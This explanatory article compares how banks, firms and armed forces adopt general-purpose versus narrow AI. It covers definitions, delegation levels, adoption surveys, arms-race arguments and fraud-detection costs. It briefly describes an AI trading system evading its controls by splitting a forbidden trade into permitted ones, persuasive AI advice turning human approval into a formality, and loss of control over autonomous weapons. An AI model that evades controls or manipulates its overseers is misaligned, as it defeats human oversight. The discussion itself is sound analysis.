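# Which High-Stakes Domains Adopt General-Purpose AI Before Narrow AI, and Why

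## General-purpose systems, narrow systems and what it means to adopt one first

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems differ in how many kinds of work they can do. A bank may use a narrow system that only estimates whether a card payment is fraudulent, alongside a general-purpose assistant that drafts letters, summarises contracts and writes software. Writers disagree about which kind organisations adopt first, and for what work, especially in fields where rivals compete, decisions are urgent and mistakes have serious consequences. Some expect these fields to adopt general-purpose AI early, and their standard examples are corporate management, fraud detection and war. Others expect banks and armies to keep using narrow systems that they have tested at length, and to use general-purpose ones mainly for advice. Both sides can cite the same bank as evidence, because "general", "adopt" and "first"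 each have more than one meaning.

### Narrow, general-purpose and in between

The distinction between narrow and general AI predates today's systems. In *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) contrasted the narrow AI of their day with artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical machine that would perform at or above the human level in a wide variety of domains, including ones new to it. They wrote that narrow AI often needs major modification or a complete redesign before it can do a new task. An AGI could learn many tasks without that expense, which is one reason they expected economic pressure to favour it. They add in a footnote that they use two categories only for simplicity and do not assume the real distinction is so clear.

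Current usage no longer requires general AI to perform at a human level. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines general-purpose AI as models or systems that can perform a variety of tasks instead of specialising in one function or domain. Its glossary defines narrow AI as AI that performs one specific task or a few very similar ones, such as ranking search results or playing chess. "General" describes range, not quality, so an assistant that attempts forty kinds of task and does half of them badly is still general-purpose, and a chess program that beats every human is still narrow. Arguments about AGI concern a machine at least as good as a person at all tasks, so they may not hold for the systems on sale in 2026.

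The best-known general-purpose systems run on large language models, which are trained on very large amounts of text and can answer questions, write, reason and use software. The most capable general-purpose models at any given time are called frontier models. An agent is a system that takes a series of actions towards a goal, usually by operating software tools.

Bengio and colleagues note that leading models pass licensing examinations in law and medicine and also write working software. *AI Narrative Breakdown* (Rehak, 2025) nevertheless classes large language models with chess programs as domain-specific AI, and calls "general purpose" a misleading marketing term. Rehak argues that a language model returns some answer to any prompt, but that judging whether the answer is useful takes a lot of knowledge of the context. This is a fair point about reliability, and it bears on how much authority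 an organisation should give these systems, but it does not show that they are limited to one task, as chess programs are.

Another way to distinguish the two kinds of system is by how developers build them. According to *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026), developers of a task-specific system start from a defined task, collect examples labelled with the right answers, and train the model to reproduce those answers. A general-purpose model learns by self-supervision, which means it fills in missing pieces of its training data, such as hidden words in a sentence. In doing so, it forms an internal representation that is useful for many tasks it wasn't trained for. Wang and colleagues conclude that a general-purpose model remains general-purpose even after someone fine-tunes it (trains it further on extra data) to make a single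 kind of prediction. The European Union's AI Act, which they quote, also mentions self-supervised training but emphasises whether a model can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks".

Under any of these definitions, a chess program is narrow and a chatbot is general-purpose, but much of what banks and armed forces buy is narrow under some and general-purpose under others. Bengio and colleagues count models that predict the structure of diverse classes of molecule as general-purpose, because researchers can adapt them. A model that learned to predict the structure of proteins cannot write a letter, but it also helps to predict how proteins interact and where small molecules bind to them.

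If molecule models count as general, payment models arguably do too. *TransactionGPT* (2025), by Visa Research, describes a model trained on a billion-scale set of card transactions that generates plausible sequences of further transactions and supports a variety of prediction and classification tasks. *CADENCE* (2026) summarises PRAGMA, a comparable family of models trained on 24 billion banking events from 26 million users. PRAGMA's developers adapted one shared core to credit scoring, fraud detection and estimates of a customer's lifetime value. Such models are usually called domain foundation models, meaning large models that learn from one kind of data and that their owners reuse for many tasks within that domain. They resemble language models in their training and fraud scorers in their subject matter. Whether fraud detection appears to rely on general-purpose or narrow AI can therefore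 depend on how these models are classified rather than on what banks do, so it is better to treat them as a separate category.

A frontier model that its developer has tuned for military use poses a milder version of the problem. It is still general-purpose by Wang and colleagues' test, even if a given headquarters uses it only to summarise reports.

Systems that combine general-purpose and narrow models are harder to classify. Bengio and colleagues define a model as a program that turns inputs into outputs, and a system as one or more models joined to other components, such as a chat window. An insurer's assistant might read a customer's email, pass the figures to an older scoring model and explain the resulting score in plain words. The scoring model could use gradient-boosted trees, a fast and widely used method that makes predictions from tables of data by adding up many small decision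 trees. The system as a whole is general-purpose, but a narrow model produces the number that settles the claim. The dependence can also run the other way. *TREASURE* (Yeh, Saini and colleagues, 2025) describes a payment model built at Visa that can flag abnormal behaviour by itself or supply numerical summaries of transactions to a separate recommendation model. For mixed systems like these, it is useful to find out which component determines the outcome.

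### Three meanings of "first", and three levels of delegation

Saying that a field adopts general-purpose AI first can mean that general-purpose AI arrives anywhere in the field, for any purpose, before narrow AI does. It can also mean that general-purpose AI is the first kind to do a particular task, such as screening payments, or the first kind to receive authority to act. These claims need different evidence. A software licence is enough to show that general-purpose AI has arrived. Showing that it was the first kind to do a task requires knowing what did the task before, and showing that it has authority requires knowing who takes the last step.

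Authority comes in degrees, and engineers have graded it for decades. The history in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) begins with a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for the remote control of undersea equipment. Three levels of delegation are enough for most purposes here, because public evidence rarely supports anything finer:

- The system advises, and a person decides and acts.
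- The system acts once a person approves.
- The system acts alone.

Finer scales use some of the same words differently. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) names five levels after the role left to the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. At the "approver" level, the agent works by itself and turns to the user only when it fails, reaches a high-risk step or needs a permission the user has reserved. On the three-level division, such an agent acts alone on ordinary steps and with approval on risky ones. An "observer" can only read the logs and press an emergency switch.

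The military has its own terms for how much control a person has over a system. The person is "in the loop" if the system must wait for approval, "on the loop" if it acts by itself while the person watches and can stop it in time, and "out of the loop" if it acts by itself and nobody can stop it in time. Under the United States directive explained in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, a lethal autonomous weapon puts the human out of the loop because it can select and engage targets after activation without further intervention by an operator.

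The Congressional Research Service points out that the American definitions of weapon autonomy rest mainly on the operator's role, not on how sophisticated the technology is. Outside weapons too, how general a system is and how much it may do without human approval are separate facts, so evidence about one is not evidence about the other. A thermostat switches on a boiler without human approval, while a frontier model in a ministry might only summarise documents for officials.

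Writers sometimes blur these boundaries. "Autonomous weapons" has no settled meaning, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, and people routinely conflate semi-autonomous, supervised and fully autonomous systems. The official wording may also change. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026, discussed in CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, ordered the secretary of defense to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that.

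A hypothetical water company shows how much the answers can differ. In 2023 it gives its office staff a language-model assistant for letters and reports, its only AI at the time. In 2024 its engineers install a narrow model that reads pressure sensors, detects burst pipes and proposes which valve to close, but the valve moves only once the engineer on duty agrees. In 2026 the company lets a language-model agent read customers' complaints and book repair crews without anyone's approval.

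General-purpose AI reached the company first, but narrow AI was the first to detect burst pipes. Neither has authority to close a valve alone, since the engineer still has to agree. A claim about authority means little unless it names the task. The booking agent, which is general-purpose, does act alone, so a journalist could truthfully write that the company gave full autonomy to general-purpose AI before it gave any to narrow AI, even though the agent's worst likely mistake is sending a van to the wrong address.

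### High stakes, opponents and time pressure

Discussions of banking and war tend to treat three separate properties as one. A task is high-stakes if an error does great harm, adversarial if somebody is trying to make the system fail, and time-pressured if a late answer is worth much less than a prompt one. Each can occur alone. A patient considering a planned hip replacement faces high stakes but has months to decide and no opponent. Two friends playing chess by post are opponents, but they have days for each move and nothing at stake. Someone whose milk is about to boil over has a few seconds to act but risks only a dirty stove.

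The properties need separate treatment because they put different demands on a system. Time pressure limits how long the system can take to answer. An opponent deliberately changes tactics, which makes the system's past performance a less reliable guide to its future performance. High stakes make each mistake more harmful, so testing and human approval become more valuable.

The three properties can vary between tasks in the same field. In an army, intercepting a missile has all three, while ordering boots may have none. Britain's financial regulators, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, measured something close to stakes when they asked firms to rate the "materiality" of each use of AI, meaning its impact on things such as the number of customers affected, the money exposed and the firm's solvency. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services*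 (2024) reports that firms rated 62% of their uses low, 22% medium and 16% high. Foundation models, the broad class of adaptable models that includes large language models, made up 17% of all uses, and firms rated 71% of these low and 12% high. These shares imply that foundation models accounted for roughly 19% of the low-stakes uses and 13% of the high-stakes ones. The gap is modest and depends on the firms' own ratings, but it would not show up in a count of all uses together.

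### Evidence of adoption

Surveys cover the most ground, but their results depend heavily on what counts as adoption. In Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), 81% of financial firms were adopting AI "at some level" and 40% had reached an advanced stage, so the adoption rate roughly halves under the stricter definition. Headline rates also don't show which kind of AI firms use. Of the firms that answered the Bank of England's survey in 2024, 75% were using AI, but the most common type of model was gradient boosting, which accounted for 32% of all uses. Firms can also adopt a system without knowing whether it helps. In Cambridge Judge Business School's *Report finds uneven AI adoption in financial services*, 55% of industry respondents, and 76% of large institutions, found the value of AI hard to measure.

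Survey figures are also hard to compare when they count different things. The regulators repeated their survey for the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), and adoption had risen to 86%, according to Jakubowski's *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption* (2026). About 80% of the firms had deployed agents and 2% gave them a high degree of autonomy, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese news article that relays the *Financial Times*. The 2024 survey also contains a figure of 2%, for fully autonomous decision-making, but the two figures cannot show a trend because the 2024 figure is a share of uses and the 2026 figure is a share of firms. The newer survey relies on self-reports from about 100 firms, so its 2% represents about two firms.

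User counts are simpler but less informative. Bengio and colleagues report that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week, which is good evidence that the systems are in use but doesn't show what tasks they do or how much authority they have. Agent counts have the same weakness. The Bank of England has 2,000 agents across 5,800 employees and expects to have 5,000, according to Technology Record's *Agentic AI marks new operational phase for financial services*. In that total, an agent that tidies meeting minutes would count the same as one that can alter records.

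Papers in which companies describe their own deployments come closest to showing which system does a task. In *Antom 3-in-1 Transformer*, Han, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran a payment foundation model for four months on the live platform of Ant International, a payments company, and measured a loss rate 37.88% below that of a comparison system, XGB-Online. This is much stronger evidence than a survey answer because the model handled real payments and was compared with a named system. However, a relative figure doesn't show how large the losses were to begin with. Yeh and colleagues likewise report a 111% gain over production systems in detecting abnormal behaviour, which could mean many extra detections or few, depending on how well the older systems performed. Companies also have more reason to publish successes than failures, and even when a new model wins a trial, the older system may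 keep running as a check or a fallback.

Official statements matter most in defence, where outsiders can observe little else, but they often describe what officials intend to do. In *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*, Lawrence (2026) reported that the Pentagon announced a pilot programme in October 2026 that will use AI to manage the classification of sensitive information. The announcement is evidence of a launch, but only later evidence can show whether officials come to rely on the system. Armed forces may also use systems that they never announce, so a ministry's silence is weak evidence that it has not adopted AI. Some official claims of adoption do not concern AI at all. Rehak quotes a 2022 German report on public administration, which found that projects labelled as AI often ran on conventional software. Official figures can also be old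 by the time they circulate. The UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* put adoption in finance at around 75%, a figure from the 2024 survey, while the regulators were still collecting the answers that would raise it to 86%.

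## The argument that rivalry, speed and high stakes favour general AI, and the main objection

Sotala and Yampolskiy's case for early general AI takes up a few paragraphs of their survey of ways to control AGI. They were discussing the "Oracle AI", a hypothetical AGI that only answers questions, rather than forecasting what software banks and armies would buy. They doubted that its owners would limit it to that role for long, and expected autonomous systems to make more and more of the decisions in any broad domain that combines high stakes, opponents and a need to act fast. The amount of general intelligence needed would depend on the domain, but they wrote that corporate management, fraud detection and warfare could plausibly use "all the intelligence they can get". An organisation whose opponents were also handing decisions to AI might have little choice but to do the same.

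The passage contains three claims: machines will act without waiting for approval (autonomy), people in some domains will want broad intelligence (generality), and rivals will push each other into delegating more (an arms race). Each could be true without the others, and some are much better supported.

### Autonomy, generality and the arms race

When time is short, a side gains an advantage by letting a machine act without a person's approval, as long as the machine's decisions are not much worse than the person's. In support, Sotala and Yampolskiy point to trading algorithms that decide within fractions of a second. They also cite the American military's aim of moving the operators of armed robots from "in the loop" to "on the loop", and missile defences that give an operator only seconds to accept or override the computer's plan.

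These examples are good evidence that organisations will let machines act with little or no human checking when a lot is at stake. They are the best evidence for that claim, but they don't support the claim about generality, because the trading algorithms and missile defences were narrow systems. Sotala and Yampolskiy even describe the missile defences as automatic, not autonomous, because they run through pre-programmed steps in a structured environment.

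The argument for generality comes mostly from trading. Market prices reflect many kinds of knowledge, so a trading algorithm can improve by getting faster or by drawing on more of them. Sotala and Yampolskiy concluded that traders would quickly exploit most advances towards general AI. The same reasoning applies to corporate management, since a decision about where to build a factory may depend on wages, tariffs, local politics and engineering.

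The argument fits fraud detection less well. Sotala and Yampolskiy give no separate reason for including fraud, and elsewhere in the survey they cite software that flags possibly stolen credit cards as an example of what autonomous systems already do. The phrase "all the intelligence they can get" also doesn't distinguish between better performance and a wider range of abilities. A bank would always like a detector that misses fewer frauds, but it may have no use for one that can also do other jobs.

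The arms-race claim applies only if opponents are delegating too. Sotala and Yampolskiy cite the economist James Miller, who argued that the more developers of AGI there are, the more risk each will accept, since each can reason that somebody else would take the risk anyway. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) develop the idea in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*. In war, they argue, AI speeds up the fighting, commanders struggle to keep pace without more AI, and the extra AI speeds it up again. They compare a firm that refuses to automate to a clothing company that still uses manual looms.

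Hendrycks and colleagues also explain why people who see the danger might still accept it. Suppose military leaders expect a 10% chance of losing control of superhuman weapons if they make them more autonomous, and a 99% chance of losing a war if they don't. They may well accept the 10% risk, and so may their enemies, although both sides would be safer if neither did. The percentages are invented, and the result depends on them. If the chance of losing the war without more autonomy were 10% instead of 99%, the same leaders might reasonably hold back.

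The arms race favours delegating control to AI, but it doesn't obviously favour any particular kind of AI. If a narrow interceptor reacts faster than a general-purpose model, rivals will race to build better narrow interceptors. Sotala and Yampolskiy allow for this possibility, since they write of giving control to "AI/AGI systems".

High stakes contribute less to the argument than speed and rivalry, which push towards machines. On their own, high stakes favour whichever decision-maker makes fewer serious mistakes, whether that is a person, a narrow system or a general one. It is also hard to find a single task that combines rivalry, speed and high stakes and needs breadth as well. Corporate management is broad but rarely requires an answer within seconds. A card payment needs an answer while the customer waits, but the question is always the same. Warfare contains tasks of both types, which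 is one reason people on either side of the debate can cite it.

### What the argument leaves out

Sotala and Yampolskiy's account suggests that these domains will adopt narrow AI before general AI. Their section on automation begins with narrow AI, which was already replacing workers. As narrow systems take over the tasks that suit them, the remaining work requires adaptability and flexibility. This work becomes a bottleneck and makes up a growing share of the economy, which increases the incentive to develop AGI to do the tasks that narrow AI couldn't.

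Sotala took the same view in a series of 2016 blog posts. *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* argues that companies will want AI that is smarter and freer to act than their competitors', and that this pressure will probably begin "when AIs are still comfortably narrow" and intensify as the systems become more general. A companion post on how AI could gain power describes one route in which simple systems of limited intelligence slowly acquire more responsibility as they learn and as people upgrade them.

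The stronger thesis, that general AI comes before narrow AI in these domains, therefore also requires general AI to become good enough for the important tasks before anybody has built an adequate narrow system for them. This could happen because a narrow system is impossible to build. For instance, a company makes few large acquisitions, and no two are alike, so there may never be enough examples to train a model that only judges acquisitions. It could also happen because building a narrow system would take longer than adapting an existing general model.

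Whether the premise holds depends on the task. It was already false in 2015 for flagging stolen cards and shooting down missiles, since narrow systems did both. It is much more plausible for jobs such as drafting a strategy paper or summarising a mixed pile of reports, which few organisations had automated when capable language models appeared. In those jobs, general-purpose AI can arrive first without having to displace a narrow system.

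### Why leaders might keep general AI as an adviser

The main objection is that people who run high-stakes organisations have strong reasons not to give a general system the authority to make their decisions, even if they are happy to consult it.

One reason is that past automation is a poor guide. Much of it took over work that organisations had already broken down into routine steps, where failures do little damage and are easy to notice. If a packing machine jams, the factory puts a person back on the line and loses an afternoon. But a company whose AI system chooses the wrong product to develop may lose hundreds of millions of dollars and find out only after the launch, when it is too late to undo the decision.

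Firms are also more willing to automate when someone else bears part of the harm from a mistake, as a customer does when a bank's software wrongly blocks their card during a holiday. But a company can't pass the losses from a failed strategy on to its customers, and an army that loses a battle can't pass its losses on to anyone.

Directors are also personally responsible to shareholders for their decisions, and an insurer might refuse to cover managers who had deliberately taken themselves out of the process. The risk would be greater because general AI is new and may well make more mistakes than experienced people do while the technology matures. On this view, general AI will spread through management, fraud departments and military headquarters, but only to make recommendations to the people who decide.

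Algorithmic trading is the obvious counterexample to the view that firms never let machines risk the firm's own money. Firms will do so if the expected profit is large enough. As Sotala points out, financial firms trust software with enormous sums despite the potential for enormous losses, and one of them, Knight Capital, lost $440 million in 2012 because of a glitch.

The trading example is a weaker reply to the objection as a whole, because trading software usually has limited authority. In many systems the sophisticated part only predicts a price, and simpler code turns the prediction into an order. Separate controls cap the size of the firm's positions, and engineers can adjust the model if they dislike what it does. Because the controls are also software, a more capable system might learn to evade them, for example by splitting one forbidden trade into two permitted ones, but a cautious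 firm would respond to that risk by keeping such a system away from its trading account. The example therefore supports the claim about autonomy but provides little support for the claim about generality.

A more persuasive reply compares general AI to a junior employee. A company doesn't let a new graduate choose its strategy, but it may let the same person do so after twenty years of gradually increasing responsibility. It could likewise supervise an AI system closely at first and give it more freedom as the system builds a record. Human strategists also make ruinous mistakes, and shareholders don't conclude that nobody should choose a strategy. A director who can point to years of good results from the system would be harder to accuse of recklessness, and a privately held company has fewer outsiders to satisfy.

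This works better where results come in quickly. A system that handles 10,000 refund requests a month can build a useful record within weeks, but one that recommends acquisitions might need decades, and its developer would have replaced it many times by then. Anyone who compares the AI to an employee also accepts the objection's point about order, since the AI starts as a supervised assistant and receives authority later.

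The objection is weaker where it assumes that accountability makes leaders cautious. Hendrycks and colleagues describe how Ford, under pressure from foreign carmakers, planned to design and build the Pinto in only 25 months and sold it with a fuel tank that could explode in rear collisions. They also describe how Boeing's rivalry with Airbus contributed to inadequate testing and pilot training before two crashes that killed 346 people. Both companies had directors, insurers and lawyers. A jury found Ford liable, but only after people had died. Neither case involved AI, but both suggest that fear of liability does not always outweigh fear of a competitor.

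Some decision-makers also have less to lose than others. Sotala accepts that the risk of a malfunction may hold back large, established companies, but argues that startups have an incentive to try autonomous AI because it could help them overtake those companies. Sotala and Yampolskiy borrow a more extreme case from Miller, in which someone on the losing side of a war releases an AGI that might be dangerous, because a small chance of rescue is better than almost certain death. The objection therefore applies more to a cautious chief executive of a successful company than to a founder with six months of cash left.

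Advising is also hard to separate from deciding. Sotala and Yampolskiy argue that even if people must formally approve each decision, they may lack the time, knowledge or confidence to check the advice. They give the example of APACHE, a computer system that advised doctors on patients' treatment. As doctors came to trust it, they might follow its recommendations automatically and find it difficult to disagree. They add that officials often follow procedures to the letter to avoid blame, and that following an AI system's recommendations would protect them even better. The objection treats a manager's fear of blame as a reason to keep people in charge, but that fear could also lead the manager to approve whatever the machine suggests.

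The APACHE example was a warning about what might happen to medical practice, not a measurement of what had happened. APACHE was also a narrow system, so the danger is not specific to general AI. Still, because of this danger, a rule requiring human approval is weak evidence that a person is really making the decision.

### Services, specialists and slow adoption

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, accepts that competition will lead to very capable AI but denies that it creates much demand for AGI agents, meaning single, self-improving systems that can do everything. Military and economic rivals want particular services, such as designing a spacecraft or disarming an opponent, and they care about the quality, reliability and cost of each one. Drexler argues that no service needs every ability, and that broad ability usually comes from coordinating narrower parts, as when a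 chemical company employs both chemists and accountants. He cites a translation system that learned to do this internally. A managing component passed fragments of a sentence to a few of the system's thousands of small networks, which developed their own specialities during training.

Drexler also separates speed from stakes. In what he calls tactical tasks, such as guiding missiles and trading, competition favours direct control by AI because fast decisions matter so much. Strategic decisions have higher stakes but are less urgent, and people may disagree about what counts as a good result. An AI system that could make an excellent decision could instead offer several excellent options, and a person could choose among them with little delay. Leaders can keep this choice even when action must be fast. The United States, for example, has planned and revised its nuclear strategy over decades,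 and that strategy provides for very rapid counterstrikes. Drexler therefore expects senior leaders to keep their authority unless someone forces them out.

This is a better account of authority than one that treats high stakes and time pressure as a single condition. Its weak point is that whoever draws up the list of options has a lot of influence over the choice, especially if the leader picks by instinct, which Drexler suggests as a way to cope with time pressure. He also acknowledges that competition may favour AI systems whose messages are perversely appealing. A leader might therefore lose much of the control over a decision while keeping the formal right to make it.

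Drexler's report is harder to apply as a forecast about narrow and general-purpose systems. In 2019 he called specialised systems the norm and described generality as "a challenge, not a default", but language models have since made it common for one product to write, translate and program. He also thought that a translation service might benefit from knowing chemistry and history, and that a full set of AI services would together be as general as AGI. A general-purpose frontier model that a bank uses for one job, under strict limits, still fits his description of a service.

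In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) argue that competition works against general AI. They expect better-matched systems to replace AI that is too expensive, unreliable or inaccurate in the areas that matter, just as markets eliminate firms that fall below the required standard. For high-stakes uses such as medicine, they recommend building the strongest specialist systems available and, where necessary, engineering ways for those systems to work together.

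They give two technical reasons. The first is the "No Free Lunch" theorem, which shows that no single learning method is best for every possible problem, so a method does well on some problems only by fitting them better than others. The second is negative transfer, in which a model performs worse on some tasks because it is also learning others that compete for its capacity or pull its training in conflicting directions. Their main practical example is AlphaFold, which made dramatic progress in predicting protein structures because its developers designed and trained it for that purpose. They doubt that a system built to both predict protein structures and fold laundry would match AlphaFold on proteins, unless it contained something like a specialist.

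The theorem supports a weaker claim than this, because it covers all conceivable problems, including patternless ones that nobody would want to solve, while the tasks in a bank or a headquarters share features such as language, arithmetic and cause and effect. Goldfeder and colleagues grant that learning several tasks together can help when the tasks share an underlying structure. Their comparison also assumes that the specialist and the generalist have similar resources. But a hospital or a bank compares a narrow system that it could afford to build with a general model on which another company has already spent billions. The general model may win even if the same billions would have produced a better specialist.

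Goldfeder and colleagues' proposal is also closer to Sotala and Yampolskiy's reasoning than their paper's title suggests. They recommend that AI research aim for the ability to learn new tasks quickly, and they would measure progress by the speed of learning. Sotala and Yampolskiy thought this adaptability would be scarce once narrow AI had done the easy work. The two papers differ over the system that finally does the task, which Goldfeder and colleagues expect to be a specialist.

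Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, focus more on how long organisations take to use AI than on which kind they use. They distinguish AI methods, the applications built from them, and the adoption of those applications, and argue that each moves at its own speed. They expect the transformative effects on the economy and society to take decades. Narayanan's slides on *AI as Normal Technology* illustrate the stages with software. Language models are the method, an AI code editor is a product, individuals who make simple apps with it are early adopters, and extreme personalisation of software would come only at the last stage, when people adapt to the technology. A reviewer for Jotwell, which reviews legal scholarship, concludes that buying more computer chips doesn't speed up the social part of the process.

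In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan say that delay arises partly because organisations have to build products, change how their staff work and deal with regulation. Critics accept much of this. The journalist Derek Thompson, to whom they were replying, agrees that effects on jobs will be slow but is far more worried about misuse. *AI is not normal technology*, a critical response to Narayanan and Kapoor's original essay, grants that adoption is slow in safety-critical areas and that a system's capability can run ahead of its reliability, but argues that they understate how much AI will change human life.

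Slow adoption favours whatever an organisation already uses. A fraud model that passed its checks years ago can keep running while a general-purpose replacement goes through them. But slow adoption doesn't by itself favour narrow AI, because a new narrow system also has to pass tests and fit into people's work.

Kapoor and Narayanan also note that attackers can do harm without going through slow organisational adoption, which complicates their own picture for contested domains. A fraudster needs no approval from a compliance department and can start using a new model the day it appears, while the bank may need months. This asymmetry gives the defender a reason to hurry that a company competing with equally slow companies lacks. This pressure doesn't determine whether the bank buys a general-purpose system or retrains its narrow one.

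### Where the predictions differ

Both sides expect narrow systems to act alone in some fast, well-defined tasks and general AI to give a lot of advice. A bank that scores payments with a narrow model and buys a language-model assistant for its investigators fits both views, so it doesn't help us choose between them.

The two views differ most directly about where general AI will first act alone. If speed and rivalry matter most, it should receive authority early in tasks where delay helps an opponent, even when mistakes have serious consequences. If accountability matters most, it should start with frequent, low-stakes and reversible tasks, such as routine customer requests, and reach contested decisions much later. The two views also differ about who goes first. Sotala's reasoning points to startups and other challengers, so early delegation by a large, profitable and closely regulated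 bank would be stronger evidence against the objection than the same step by a new company.

The arms-race claim implies that when one army or firm stops requiring approval and gains from it, its rivals will soon follow, including some that had said they wouldn't, and that an accident will interrupt this only briefly. If the objection is right, most rivals will wait until they have seen a long track record, and a serious accident will lead to lasting restrictions.

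As general models improve, whether they replace existing narrow systems will test the claim about generality. If broad intelligence is what fraud detection and warfare lack, general models should eventually take over scoring payments and identifying targets. Goldfeder and colleagues would expect narrow systems to keep doing this work, perhaps with a general model that calls on them and explains their results.

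The disagreement about strategy is the hardest for outsiders to settle. Drexler expects leaders to go on choosing, while Sotala and Yampolskiy expect their approval to become a formality, but a person signs the order in both cases. Counting how often leaders reject the AI system's advice would help a little, but they might rarely reject it either because they have stopped checking or because the advice is good. A better test would be to mix deliberately bad recommendations with real ones during an exercise and count how many the leaders approve.

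## How speed, cost, data and error costs decide between general and narrow systems

Rivalry and accountability affect a whole organisation, but organisations choose AI systems task by task. A system that suits a bank's investigators may be useless for screening its payments. The choice between general and narrow AI depends mostly on seven features of the task: the time allowed for each decision, the number of decisions, the supply of past cases labelled with the right answer, drift (changes in the data after training, including those opponents cause on purpose), the variety of inputs, the ease of checking the output, and the size and reversibility of errors.

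Card fraud is a good worked example because usable figures exist for it. *Explainability Solution Space* (Mestre, Albert and colleagues, 2026) describes a fraud detector at a European retail bank. It scores about 4.2 million card payments a day, roughly 0.08% of them fraudulent, and has 200 milliseconds for each. The detector uses gradient-boosted trees and 87 inputs, such as the amount, the type of merchant and the customer's spending over the past hour. It catches 83% of frauds, and 71% of the payments it flags are fraudulent. The bank is a representative profile, not a particular deployment, so these figures are plausible inputs for a calculation but aren't evidence of what any real bank has adopted.

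### Time allowed per decision

The bank has 200 milliseconds to prepare the inputs, score the payment and produce an explanation. A narrow system can do all this well within the limit. *KONTOGRAPH* (2026) describes a narrow system that checks payments for money laundering under the same limit. In repeated runs, it finished 99% of payments within 3.6 to 8 milliseconds, depending on what else the computer was doing.

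Large language models are much too slow to judge a card payment within 200 milliseconds. *SR-Fraud* (Tan, Ma and Zhang, 2026) tested three of them on payment data from the cryptocurrency company Coinbase. They took between 0.8 and 1.35 seconds on average to judge a payment, while CatBoost, a widely used version of gradient-boosted trees, took less than a tenth of a second. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page lists a mode that runs up to 2.5 times as fast for twice the price, but a similar speed-up would only cut 0.8 seconds to 0.32. A small language model that returns a single number might eventually fit within 200 milliseconds, but the models people mean by general AI do not. Some trading decisions allow far less time than a card payment.

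A time limit of minutes or hours favours general-purpose models, because the alternative is usually a person. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, simulated the cyber defences of a very large computing company, where a language model received about 85 alerts a day and took between 0.9 and 6 seconds to assess each one. Assuming a human analyst needs 20 minutes per alert, a day's alerts would take a person about 28 hours of work and the model less than nine minutes.

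When a decision can take several weeks, people can do the work in time, so the model's speed matters less, although the model may still be cheaper. Time pressure therefore favors general-purpose AI most when a decision is too urgent for the available staff but can wait a few seconds. The argument that urgent domains will adopt general AI early doesn't account for decisions that can't wait that long.

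### Number of decisions and cost

A narrow system costs a lot to build and very little to run. Canale estimates the computing cost of the simulated detectors at under $0.0003 per million events. General-purpose models have the opposite pattern. Relins and Birks (2026) point out in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, a paper about policing, that each new use of an existing general model costs only as much as writing a prompt, but the user then pays for every call.

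Suppose a narrow system costs $500,000 to build and a general model costs 1 cent per decision. The general model becomes the more expensive choice after 50 million decisions. The bank would reach that number in 12 days, while a police unit that makes 200 decisions a day would need almost 700 years. The unit has no financial reason to build a narrow system unless it would be much more accurate.

At the same illustrative price of 1 cent per call, the bank would spend $42,000 a day running a general model on every payment. It could instead use a narrow scorer to check every payment and pass on the most suspicious 0.5%, or 21,000 payments. If a general model investigated these more thoroughly, at an assumed 50 cents each, the bank would spend $10,500 a day. At these prices, using the scorer first is cheaper as long as it passes on fewer than 2% of payments.

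Actual prices vary widely. Providers charge by the token, a short piece of text that a model reads or writes. The costs in the table are for an assumed call of 1,500 input tokens and 100 output tokens. The list prices come from OpenAI's *Pricing*, Google Cloud, Anthropic's *Claude Model Pricing* (2026) and the Fable 5.2 page, all from the second half of 2026.

| Model | Price per million tokens (input / output) | Cost of one short call | Cost of 4.2 million calls |
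|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $0.20 / $1.20 | $0.0004 | about $1,800 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | $0.30 / $2.50 | $0.0007 | about $2,900 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | $3 / $15 | $0.006 | about $25,000 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $5 / $25 | $0.01 | $42,000 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 / $40 | $0.016 | about $67,000 |

One cent is therefore a reasonable price for a large model but far too high for a small one. Fifty cents pays for quite a long investigation, since a call to Fable 5.2 with 40,000 tokens of input and 4,000 of output costs 48 cents. The same call would cost 12 cents on OpenAI's mid-range GPT-6 Sol, which is priced at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. These estimates are low for models that reason at length before they answer, because providers such as Google Cloud bill reasoning as output.

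The figures also go out of date quickly. On 30 July 2026, OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) announced an 80% price cut for Luna. At the new price, running Luna on every payment costs less than investigating 21,000 of them at 50 cents each. Cost alone no longer rules out general-purpose models for high-volume tasks, although the 200-millisecond limit still does. Computing capacity can also run short even when there is enough money, as it has at the Pentagon.

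The bank's narrow scorer misses 17% of about 3,360 frauds a day, or roughly 570. Even if a general model costing $42,000 a day caught all of them without adding false alarms, the bank would pay about $74 for each extra fraud caught. That might be worthwhile for bank transfers of thousands of dollars but not for small card purchases.

### Labelled cases and drift

A narrow system usually needs many past cases labelled with the correct answer. The bank has more than a million frauds a year to learn from. A navy that has seen four cases of sabotage to undersea cables has too few to train a narrow model to recognise another. Payment foundation models need fewer labelled cases because they learn first from unlabelled transactions.

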